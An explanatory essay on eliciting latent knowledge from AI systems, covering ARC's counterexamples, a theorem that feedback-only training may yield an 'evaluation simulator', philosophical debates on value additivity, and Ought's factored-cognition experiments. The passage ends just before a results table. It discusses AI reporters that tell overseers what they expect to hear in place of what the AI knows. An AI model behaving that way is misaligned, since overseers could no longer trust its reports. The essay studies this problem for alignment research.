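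The breaker's counterexample is that this may take too much computation. The predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. Science changes people's picture of the world only by steps that they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the vault's AI, and within that limit the assistants may not learn everything the predictor knows. A reporter that reasons like the best-informed human they can produce would then pass every test and still miss a theft that can be detected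 only with the knowledge they didn't reach.

Even if people can answer the parts and judge the steps that combine them, this counterexample leaves a gap between what people can learn by splitting questions and what the AI knows. It also conflicts with Christiano's hope that an HCH tree could learn everything a computation knows using slightly more resources than running the computation takes. But the argument depends on limited resources, and ARC offered it only as plausible. With far more resources, the assistants might explain everything, and an overseer with one important question might be willing to spend that much.

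Imitative generalisation is a proposal that skips the work of explanation. A computer searches directly for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, and people then adopt the result. They could use the new model to operate the vault and label what happened, even though they had not discovered it by doing science. The breaker replies that the model that predicts best may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could forecast every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything. Similarly, if the ethics board adopted the AI's biology wholesale, it would have K but might no longer have any term for pain or harm, which its members wanted to ask about.

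ARC uses the term "ontology mismatch" for cases where an AI's concepts differ from human ones. For example, an AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, or use principles that don't refer to individuals' beliefs to predict how a society will change. Christiano and colleagues were most worried about messier cases, in which a human would not recognise the AI's internal structures as abstractions. They pointed out that researchers who examined the large language models of the time could identify some of the computations but not many others.

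### Would people recognise the right translation?

The builder responds to the mismatch with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a program that turns it into video, so that we can watch ourselves walking around and talking. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code. But once we had it, we could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to chairs, cats and one another, which might take only a few years. When we found the true correspondence, it might be obvious that it was right, and our understanding would "click into place".

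ARC found this encouraging but not sufficient. It wanted a procedure by which people could tell a correct translation from an incorrect one, for any Bayes net they might receive. The procedure could be too slow for practical use, as long as a team of people, or a tree of the kind used in debate or amplification, could carry it out given enough time. Without such a procedure, a search for a translation that looks right to people might well return the human simulator, which looks right to them by design.

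The reply also works better for diamonds than for K. People had the concept of a diamond long before anyone gave them the code, so they can tell when they have found what they are looking for. Experts might eventually recognise what K corresponds to in the chemistry of a cell. But the board still would not know whether K marks the limit of its concern for animals, because its members had no settled view of that limit to compare with the discovery.

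If labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, their inner workings might. ARC considered several penalties that training could apply to the human simulator. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator when the predictor is small, because the simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and for a large enough predictor the translator will be more complicated than the simulator. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection. Another idea is to compare answers across cases. If two thefts are nearly identical but the owners could detect only one of them, a reporter that mentions only that one is probably imitating the owners. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, although Christiano and colleagues thought this argument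 was far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Questions that have a clear answer

All these counterexamples concern plain facts. Anyone who knew what had happened in the vault would know whether the diamond was still there. ARC deliberately considered only questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers are clear to anyone who understands the situation. Christiano and colleagues call this "narrow" elicitation, and it excludes borderline cases and the explanation of new concepts.

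ARC uses two examples to show where the boundary lies. In one, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party. If a virus made them ill, the AI should ideally say that there was miasma, because something real is producing the pattern that people use the word to describe. If a terrorist poisoned them, it should say that there was none, even though the overseers would infer miasma from the same evidence. But ARC would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of the training method, because the human theory is too poor to determine the right answer. Deciding how the AI ought to use the word would be a philosophical problem.

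In the other example, the AI builds a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so ARC does not require a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" The overseers can instead ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI can't give the object on the plate a history like this, it can say that something happened that humans can't understand, and the overseers know to be wary.

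Neither example helps much with the colonies. The board needs to know whether the colonies matter, and tracing their history would only show that nobody has tampered with them. "Do the colonies feel pain?" may also be more like the question about miasma than the question about the diamond, because the human concept of pain may be too crude to determine an answer for creatures this unfamiliar. Christiano and colleagues similarly wrote that people might need concepts and conceptual clarity they currently lack to determine whether an alien form of life is morally valuable. They proposed to leave such questions to wiser people in the future and to use ELK to keep humans safe in the meantime. ELK could therefore fully meet ARC's standard without answering the board's question.

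### A proof that feedback alone gives no guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a theorem about the two reporters in the narrow case. It gives the example of an AI that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The AI may learn to predict which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct, and the two differ only for bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

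The theorem uses a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for the AI's decisions and for the reward it receives. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. An AI is robustly capable across a set of circumstances if it earns the highest expected reward possible in each of them. An evaluation simulator is an AI that says whatever the evaluator would believe. The theorem makes four assumptions:

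1. Training rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the circumstances that training covers.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one other circumstance.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between AIs that are robustly capable in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

It follows that the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

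The proof compares an AI that aims to give the most probable answer, given what it observes, with one that aims to match the evaluator. Where the evaluator is always right, the same answers achieve both aims. An AI that aims to match the evaluator everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. Where the evaluator errs, this AI repeats the error even though it has the information to answer correctly.

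The result depends heavily on the indifference assumption, and the rest of the proof is fairly short. Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest AI. The theorem doesn't show how likely such strategies are to fail. It would not apply to a training method that favoured direct translators, for instance because they are simpler, since that method would not be indifferent. Nor would it apply to a method that inspects the AI's internal computation and rewards the AI for reporting what the inspection finds. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, as a direction for future work, but offer no solution of their own.

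A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, then every robustly capable AI is dishonest, because imitating the evaluator earns more reward than honesty. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best answers depend on the facts and giving an answer doesn't change those facts. Random mistakes need not have this effect, but a board that shared one misreading of K would train the AI to repeat that reading in public even though it had the correct one.

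Both theorems assume that the AI and its developers model the world with the same variables, so the failure they describe can occur even if the AI has no alien concepts. Alien concepts make the problem harder to state. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world, but leave the question open.

### Whether facts are enough to extend a concept

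ELK seemed attractive partly because it might avoid the problem of teaching values to an AI. Its training questions are factual, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The AI would learn human concepts from the answers, and people would apply their own values to what it then told them. Alex Flint and others argued that concepts and values are hard to separate this cleanly. People revise their concepts when they meet something unfamiliar, and how they revise them depends on what they want to use them for.

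Flint had seen this happen at a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot then arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have extended the category in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. The earlier list of licensed and unlicensed pilots gave them no basis for choosing.

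In a more troubling example, a robot surgeon operates on a pet dog and leaves its whole body mirror-imaged, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but the molecules of living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and the reversed dog starves because it cannot digest any food on Earth. A person who had never heard of this property would have labelled the dog healthy. If the vault's AI mirror-imaged the diamond, nobody would mind. To work out that a mirror-imaged dog should not count as "healthy" but a mirror-imaged diamond may still count as "in the vault", an AI needs information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds, which the factual labels do not provide.

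Flint and others tried to develop this into an impossibility proof. Suppose a method can use the cases that people have labelled to find at least one new case where the answer is "yes", without ever giving a false "yes". Its users could add the new answers to the labelled set and run the method again. If every round found another case, the process could stop only once it had answered all of them, including cases so strange that people would need to revise their concepts. Those answers would depend on human values, which the original labels did not contain. The method might stop before it reached such cases, but then it would have to identify which cases would make people revise their concepts, which also depends on their values.

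Flint and others said that they had not found a formal proof, and critics identified several gaps in the argument:

- **Each round may not find a new case.** Running a method again on its own output adds no information about the world. If the original labels are compatible with two ways of extending a concept, a method that must never wrongly say "yes" has to say "no" wherever the two disagree, and the process stalls.
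- **Errors build up.** A method that is wrong once in about a thousand cases would make some five hundred mistakes while labelling half a million, and each would become training data for later rounds.
- **The argument changes its subject.** It begins with cases that have objective answers and ends with cases where the meaning of the question is unclear. An AI could label the unclear cases "ambiguous", and a planner could avoid them. Someone who wants to protect a diamond can choose plans that leave it recognisably whole, without deciding whether diamond dust still counts.
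- **Factual labels may reveal something about values.** If every pilot in the training data was either licensed and experienced or neither, an AI could notice when the two come apart and decline to answer.

Flint replied to the last of these that an AI can't tell which differences from its training data matter without knowing what people value. Even a diamond in a new position is unlike anything in the data, and an AI that refused to judge such cases would be useless.

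The critics' points defeat the attempted proof, but they don't show that factual labels can settle how to extend a concept, and the dog example is still a warning. Splitting the question would help with the dog if someone thought to ask whether it could digest its food, since people already care about that and the answer is a plain fact. No such familiar fact is known for K. The board could avoid every ambiguous case, as the planner does, but if all forty thousand colonies are ambiguous, it would have to forbid the drilling.

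### Recovering values from mistaken beliefs

A more hopeful result is that evaluators' judgments can reveal what they value even when they misunderstand what an AI did, provided we know what they believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with a real case in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball. The evaluators approved because, from the camera's angle, the hand seemed to be holding the ball. Someone who knew they believed this could still infer from their approval that they value grasping.

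Lang and Forré assume that a person values an outcome as a weighted sum of its features:

value = Σ (how far each feature is present) × (how much the person likes it)

The person's rating follows the same formula, except that it uses how far she *believes* each feature is present. Suppose an evaluator cares only about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it damages the table. She rates one video 5, believing it shows a clean grasp, and another 2, believing it shows a grasp and some damage. Grasping is then worth 5 to her and damage −3, so an outcome with damage and no grasp would be worth −3, although she has never rated one. This calculation requires knowing what she believed about each video, but it works even if she was wrong about both.

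A person's ratings generally leave some ambiguity about her values, but this ambiguity disappears if the model of her beliefs is complete. One sufficient condition is that her beliefs "linearly cover" the combinations of features that can occur, meaning that every such combination is a weighted sum of combinations that she believes she has seen. If the evaluator in the example never believed that any video showed damage, her ratings would be the same whatever weight she gave to damage.

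In practice, nobody has a list of the features by which a person judges things, or of her beliefs about those features. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can be used instead, if a linear map translates it into the person's own features consistently with her beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model might supply such a set, but they have not tested this preliminary proposal. The map must also translate into features that the person already uses. If K is not among the board's features, it has no term in the sum and affects a colony's value only through features that the board recognises. If K is among them but the board has never believed that one colony had more of it than another, the ratings don't determine its weight.

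## Value differences that show only in the whole

Lang and Forré's formula gives each feature of an outcome its own weight and adds up the results. Many philosophers deny that value works this way. If they are right, a group of people could correctly judge the worth of every part of an outcome, add up their judgements, and still be wrong about the whole.

### Organic unities

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called a whole "organic" if its intrinsic value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from its effects. Moore thought that a person's awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness can't supply the rest of the value on its own, because being aware of something dull may be worth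 nothing.

Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, asks whether a human life is worth the total of what its days are worth, which is the simplest view. Suppose that one life gets steadily better and another has equally good days in the reverse order. Anyone who thinks the first life is better must reject the simplest view, and a panel that scored each day separately would rate the two lives the same.

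Moore also insisted that a part has the same value wherever it occurs. A valuable whole can have worthless parts, just as two stones make a pair although neither stone is a pair. On his account, people who each judge a single part can value it correctly, and the error comes from adding up their answers.

Moore's principle is still in dispute. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that a thing's goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, while admitting that it seems unpopular in both ethics and economics.

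### A case with two features

Suppose an outcome has two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The outcome is worth +1 if the features match and −1 if they differ.

| | Second feature present | Second feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| **First feature present** | +1 | −1 |
| **First feature absent** | −1 | +1 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, outcomes with the first feature are worth 0 on average, and so are outcomes without it. The same is true of the second feature, so someone who sees only one feature learns nothing about the outcome's value.

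No way of scoring the features separately will fix this. An additive rule gives the first feature a score *f*, gives the second a score *g*, and adds them, so that v(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*). Any such rule satisfies

v(1,1) − v(1,0) − v(0,1) + v(0,0) = 0,

because each of the four scores occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Here the left side is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave a test for additivity in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard work on choices that involve several goals. The test compares two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of both features or neither, and the second gives an even chance of only the first feature or only the second. Each feature therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being present in either lottery. A person's values are additive if and only if she is indifferent between the lotteries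 in every such pair. Keeney and Raiffa called this condition additive independence. The matching case violates it as much as possible, because the first lottery always yields +1 and the second always −1.

Adding scores also fails for a board that only has to say yes or no. Such a board doesn't need exact values, but the two matching outcomes, which are the good ones, would both have to reach some threshold, and the other two would both have to fall short. This is impossible because each pair of outcomes uses the same four scores once, so both pairs have the same total. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling, 2023) gives a proof of this kind about reasons for action. One of its examples is a bomb that explodes only if a switch in London and a switch in Chicago are in opposite positions.

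The bomb also shows why matching features don't by themselves prevent splitting. A person who can see only the London switch or only the Chicago switch can't tell whether there is any reason to panic. But each can report the position of their switch, and anyone who knows how the bomb works can combine the reports. Likewise, if people can tell whether each feature is present, and someone gives them the matching rule, they will recover the value every time. Factored cognition doesn't require the combining step to be addition. The choice of questions does matter, because "Is the switch up?" has a useful answer and "How alarming is this switch?" does not. A tree in which people rate the worth of each part loses the information that the combining step needs.

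The matching rule is also sensitive to error, because a single mistake reverses the verdict. If each of the two answers is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the verdict is right about 90 per cent of the time. The problem grows if there are twenty features and the value depends on whether an even number of them are present. Someone who sees nineteen of the twenty still learns nothing about the value, and twenty independent answers that are each 95 per cent reliable produce the right verdict only about 56 per cent of the time. Prover-estimator debate has to reject this kind of argument as unstable.

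### Testing one feature at a time

One of the board's subquestions was whether the agency may treat two colonies differently if they differ only in K. Philosophers often use tests like this. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) recounts James Rachels's 1975 argument that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. In one of his cases, a man drowns his cousin. In the other, a man who has come to do the same finds his cousin already drowning and lets him drown. Neither man seems to have acted worse, so Rachels concluded that the difference can't matter in euthanasia either.

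Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that arguments like this assume an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two of his reasons for doubting this. First, someone could construct another pair of cases, equally well matched, in which the killing does seem far worse. By Rachels's reasoning, the difference between killing and letting die would then both matter and not matter. Second, Kagan asked why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied. Multiplication is exactly right for the matching features, if each counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent.

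The board could make the same mistake with K. It might compare two colonies that never react to damage and differ only in K, see no reason to treat them differently, and conclude that K is irrelevant. But K might still matter when colonies do react to damage. The inference is safe only if K is separable from the other features, meaning that whether it is better for a colony to have K doesn't depend on its other features. The board can't assume this about a property it doesn't understand.

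### Reasons that change with their surroundings

Jonathan Dancy went further than Moore. He argued that a consideration can be a reason for an act in one case, no reason at all in another, and a reason against it in a third, a view known as holism about reasons. His entry on *Moral Particularism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. You then have no reason to believe that it is red, rather than a reason that is outweighed. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that does not make it any better.

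Dancy also objects to finding out what a feature contributes by considering it alone. That is like measuring what one footballer contributed to a win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field. A judge who sees only one part of a question is in a similar position. She can value that part correctly if Moore is right, but if Dancy is right, there may be no correct answer to whether it counts for or against until she knows more about the case.

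Splitting could still work if the changes follow rules. Suppose a promise gives you a reason to act unless you made it under duress or promised something immoral. A tree can then have separate questions for whether you made a promise, whether you were under duress, and whether the promised act was immoral. Dancy replies that the list of exceptions has no obvious end. He adds that the absence of duress isn't itself a reason to keep the promise, because it only allows the promise to count as a reason. This distinction matters for a theory of reasons, but a tree can work without it as long as it includes all the questions.

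*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a later entry in the same encyclopedia, reports that Dancy's opponents made much the same point, that holism doesn't rule out writing down the rules by which reasons change. Selim Berker argued that Dancy's side needs such rules. He said that if no finite rule leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict, it is unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything.

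Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that some reasons never change. He thinks it is hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. If so, the board can judge at least one part of the question in isolation. If drilling would make the colonies suffer, that would count against drilling whatever else was true. The board would still have to find out whether the colonies can suffer.

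### When the features mean nothing to people

The matching rule was easy to use because people knew what the features were, could state the rule, and knew which outcomes were good. A value difference that shows only in the whole can lack any of these, and each gap causes a different problem.

Suppose first that a colony has K exactly when two quantities, *p* and *q*, match. The AI builds an instrument for each that reads "high" or "low", but no one on the board knows what the instruments measure. The board can still sort all forty thousand colonies by reading the instruments and applying the rule, but it cannot judge whether the rule is right. If someone had wired the *q* instrument the other way round, colonies whose readings now match would have readings that differ, and the board would be just as willing to accept a rule that protected colonies with differing readings. Because the board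 doesn't know what *p* and *q* are, it has no reason to prefer any of the sixteen ways to divide the four combinations of readings into those that matter and those that don't.

People can judge the value of a whole much better when they understand its features. Brown discusses a view, which Graham Oddie drew from Kant, that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Readers can accept or reject this because they know what virtue and happiness are.

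The board could test the rule for *p* and *q* on animals it already has views about. If the readings matched in every animal its members care about, and differed in every living thing they don't care about, that would be evidence for the rule. But another rule might fit all the same cases and give different results for the colonies.

### When only the AI can state the rule

Suppose now that K depends on all of thirty familiar features, such as whether the colony is growing, whether neighbouring cells pulse together, and whether the film pulls back from heat. Biologists can check each one. The AI can state briefly in its own concepts how K depends on them, but the only way to state this in human terms is to list every combination and say which ones have K.

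The list would have only four lines if there were two features, and the board could memorise it, but with thirty features it has more than a billion. The board could check only a tiny sample of these lines, and it would need some independent way to tell whether a line is right. Debate would not solve this problem, because an opposing AI could point to a line that it says is wrong, but the board would still have to decide whether a colony with those thirty features matters, which is what it wanted to know.

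Splitting can still work if the AI's rule has intermediate steps that people recognise. For example, ten of the features might together show that a colony remembers injuries, and another ten that it acts to avoid them. People could judge each step and then combine three or four results instead of thirty. But if the intermediate steps also involve concepts that only the AI has, the board will have the same difficulty with each step as it had with K.

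### When human values give no verdict yet

In the remaining case, the board members can tell which colonies have K and know everything else about the colonies that they are able to understand. They still have no view about whether K matters, because none of their existing values favours either answer. There is then no answer for people to find by working through the tree, however well they do each part.

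Something similar happened with the concept of death. Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped, so nobody had to decide which of these losses was death. Once a machine could keep the heart beating, doctors could answer every factual question about a patient and still not know whether the patient was dead. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed an answer to this question, which the older concept of death had left open, and many countries adopted some version of it.

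The board should not treat its lack of a verdict on K as a judgement that K is unimportant. Brown describes an argument by Michael Zimmerman that some states of affairs are too indeterminate to have any value, even zero. For example, someone who is either virtuous or unhappy might be virtuous and happy, virtuous and unhappy, or vicious and unhappy, and these differ so much in value that the description as a whole has none. "This colony has K" may likewise cover possibilities that the board would value very differently if it could tell them apart. If a subquestion asks for a score from 0 to 10, a worker who has no verdict may enter 5 or 0, and the combining step will use that number as if it were a judgement.

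### Do evaluative concepts have a pattern?

Ordinary ethics has a case much like the one in which only the AI can state the rule. Words like "cruel" and "courageous" describe something and also evaluate it, and philosophers call the concepts they express thick. Non-cognitivists, who hold that evaluations express attitudes rather than state facts, claim that a thick concept separates into a descriptive component and an evaluative one. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that they think someone could master the descriptive component without making any evaluation. If that were true, one worker could check whether an act fits the description of cruelty and another could judge how bad such acts are.

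John McDowell argued in 1981 that thick concepts can't be split into parts in this way. Cruel acts might include leaving a dog tied up in the sun, telling a certain joke at a funeral, and refusing to speak to someone for a week. An outsider who doesn't understand why people object to cruelty might see nothing that these acts share, and so couldn't predict what else people would call cruel. Philosophers use the term "shapelessness" for the idea that the things an evaluative concept covers need not share any pattern that can be described in non-evaluative terms. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be reduced to simpler ones must accept shapelessness, and with it a radical form of holism.

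Shapelessness is compatible with the common view that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In principle, a list could describe every possible act in neutral terms and mark each one cruel or not cruel. But someone without the concept of cruelty would see no pattern in the list and couldn't extend it. A team of such people, each checking one physical feature of an act, could never work out whether the act was cruel. If "matters morally" is shapeless too, the board can't reduce its question to neutral biological ones and combine the answers mechanically. Someone who has the concept must make the final judgement, and must consider a large part of the case together to do so.

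Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that evaluative concepts can't be shapeless, because people learn them. A child hears a limited number of examples and then applies the word to new acts, mostly in agreement with everyone else. This would be inexplicable if the acts had nothing in common that she could pick up on. They concluded that the acts must share a pattern, even if no philosopher has written it down.

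*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* summarises a related argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge that people could be skilled at moral judgement only if a finite number of considerations serve as reasons and other factors affect those reasons in regular ways. One objection is that moral skill might cover a wide range of cases and still fail in completely new circumstances, as the colonies would be. In *Shapelessness in context*, Vayrynen (2014) replies to McDowell in a different way, arguing that the factors that make evaluative terms look shapeless have nothing to do with evaluation and affect many other terms too. If that is right, questions about value are no harder to split than many questions that aren't about value.

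The argument from learning seems sound, but it offers little help to a judge who sees only parts. People recognise a friend's face at a glance. If thirty people each saw one small square of a photograph of that face, they probably couldn't recognise it between them, and they wouldn't know how to write a rule for combining their descriptions. A computer can combine the squares, so the squares do contain the pattern. But this mainly shows that an AI could learn the pattern of human concern, not that people could check, one piece at a time, what the AI had learned.

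The argument also doesn't solve Flint's problem of how to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. Several patterns fit equally well with the animals that shaped people's concern, and these patterns may give different answers about a colony that learns but feels nothing.

### Turning a relation into a question

A defender of splitting can reply that if two features matter only in combination, the tree should ask about the combination. Oddie did this with Kant's view. Suppose that the four possibilities have these values:

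| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| **Virtuous** | 6 | 4 |
| **Vicious** | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 if the person is virtuous and subtracts 2 if she is vicious, so no separate scores for virtue and happiness can produce these totals. Oddie replaced happiness with desert, which is present when a virtuous person is happy or a vicious person is unhappy. If virtue is worth 4 and desert is worth 2, addition gives all four totals. Some defenders of additive reasons treat the bomb example similarly. They say the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and the switches matter only because they determine whether it will.

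This method can't always make the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. If one of the four combinations is better than the other three, and those three are equally good, no choice of two yes-or-no features will give the right totals. A tree can still handle this case, because it doesn't have to add values and can include a question about whether the best combination is present.

Brown shows that the values of the parts can always be made to add up to the value of the whole if anything can count as a part. For the matching features, the parts could be four statements of the form "this is not the outcome with …". Ruling out either matching outcome is worth −1, and ruling out either of the others is worth +1. If both features are present, three of the statements are true, worth −1, +1 and +1, which gives the correct total of +1. This would not help an overseer, because these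 numbers can only be worked out from the values of the four complete outcomes. Brown claims only that the sums will be correct, not that the parts explain the value of the whole, and he thinks that in practice only the values of the complete possibilities matter.

The reply helps the board only if someone thinks of the right relation and people can judge it without seeing everything. Brown mentions a painting that is good because its two halves contrast, although neither half contains any contrast. Two people who each saw one half could describe it to a third, who could then say whether the halves contrast. But if they didn't know that contrast mattered, they might describe the brushwork and leave out the colours. People also can't ask about every possible relation, because even thirty features form 435 pairs and more than a billion larger groups. In debate, the AIs search for the relations,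 and an honest debater can name the one that its opponent left out. That should work for relations that people recognise as important once they hear of them.

In the example with the two instruments, K is itself a relation between *p* and *q*, and the tree can include the question of whether they match. People can answer this without knowing what either quantity is. The tree can also include the question of whether it matters that they match. This is a good question, but listing it separately does not make it any easier for the board to answer.

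### Distinctions that nobody could ever understand

The defender has another reply for distinctions that people could never understand. She might say that human values are whatever people would care about if they were well informed and thought for long enough. If no amount of teaching could make K intelligible to anyone, no human would ever care about it, so human values can't depend on it. The board may then ignore K and decide based on pain, damage and other things its members understand. An advantage of this reply is that it stops an AI from justifying almost anything by appealing to a concept that nobody can check.

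But people can care about something without understanding what it consists in. A woman who knows no chemistry wants water that won't make her ill, and which water that is depends on molecules she may never understand. Similarly, the board wants to avoid causing suffering. If suffering in these colonies consists in having K, then what the board's existing values require depends on K, whether or not anyone can grasp it. The board would also be worse off than the woman, because bad water eventually makes someone ill, while a colony's suffering might never show in behaviour people could interpret. So the reply succeeds only if K would have to matter in its own right, and fails if K determines whether something people already care about is present.

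Moore would have rejected the reply's starting point. He thought intrinsic value belongs to things in themselves, so a colony might matter even if no human could ever see why. On his view, the defender has replaced a question about what is good with a question about what humans would favour. Someone who thinks that only what people would endorse on reflection is valuable will see no difference between these questions. The board asked whether destroying a colony would be wrong for the colony's own sake. That sounds like Moore's question, but the board's members may well disagree about what it means.

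The reply also depends on the claim that K is beyond human understanding, which the board cannot yet verify. The AI's definitions of K have not helped the board so far, but this is only weak evidence for the claim, since people would expect the same trouble when they start learning any difficult concept. The board could not rely on the reply until people had seriously tried to learn K and failed.

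## Experiments in which each person saw only one part

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought and a team at OpenAI tested whether human judges who see very little of a question can still settle it. They chose questions with known answers, such as what a critic thought of a film or how a ball on a string will move, so they could tell when splitting a question had gone wrong. The ethics board couldn't check its result against a known answer, but its members would also have to answer small questions and judge whether the answers settle a larger one.

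### Splitting the work of answering

Ought first had people split up the work of answering a question. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. They mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and each person usually had 90 seconds per task. A question that takes one reader five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought (2018) was confident participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice, but doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

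*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes another Ought experiment, in which volunteers took turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website. Each puzzle required some mathematics and a computer program. Each volunteer had ten minutes and then handed their notes and code to someone new. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four.

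One puzzle passed through 41 people without anyone fixing a mistake in a single line of the code, because nobody could both understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes. Another player remembered opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. That player made the most progress when someone had left a job that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Harth's account of subproblems predicts this, because a later player can use a test for primes without knowing how it works but has to read disorganized notes in full.

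The low success rate is weak evidence against splitting problems into parts. Most volunteers worked on only a few puzzles, nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone, and some participants couldn't have solved puzzles like these by themselves. The relay also let each player see everything earlier players had left, so it mainly tested what people can do with very little time.

### Splitting the work of checking

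In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the production of answers to splitting up the evaluation of answers that experts had already produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for the change. If experts can already answer a question, the answer doesn't need to be rebuilt from small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Splitting the production of any interesting answer had required enormous trees. Finally, an AI that can't imitate a human answer exactly needs some measure of which attempts are better, and a demonstration alone doesn't provide one.

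In the new set-up, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered rival answers, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who also had to choose between two rival answers and could ask further questions. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and location of quotations from the review.

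The method did not work reliably. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but many of the strategies they tried depended on the particular rules or only suited music reviews. The trees also grew too large again. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions in 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore only one path through the tree, which made the method close to debate.

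### Claims about film reviews

Ought's next experiment replaced live questioning with arguments that experts wrote in advance. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The procedure was as follows:

1. An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
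2. The expert built a "claim tree", which consisted of a few subclaims supporting the main claim and quotes from the review supporting each subclaim.
3. A different expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and said how likely it was to be valid. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and had to assume that the subclaims were true.
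5. The main claim counted as true only if every step passed, so one weak step was enough to sink it.

At least four people judged each step. To combine their answers, Ought chose a percentile and a threshold. For example, if four judges think a step is 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent likely to be valid, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, and the step fails if that is below the threshold. A low percentile gives more influence to the most doubtful judges.

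The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Ought compared the full trees (depth 2), which had about four steps each, with two simpler versions. At depth 1, the judges saw the main claim with quotes but no subclaims, and at depth 0 they saw only the claim. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median answer was 50 per cent, and when they had to choose between true and false they were right about only 20 of the original 51 claims.

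In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. "Fitted" means that Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80 per cent.

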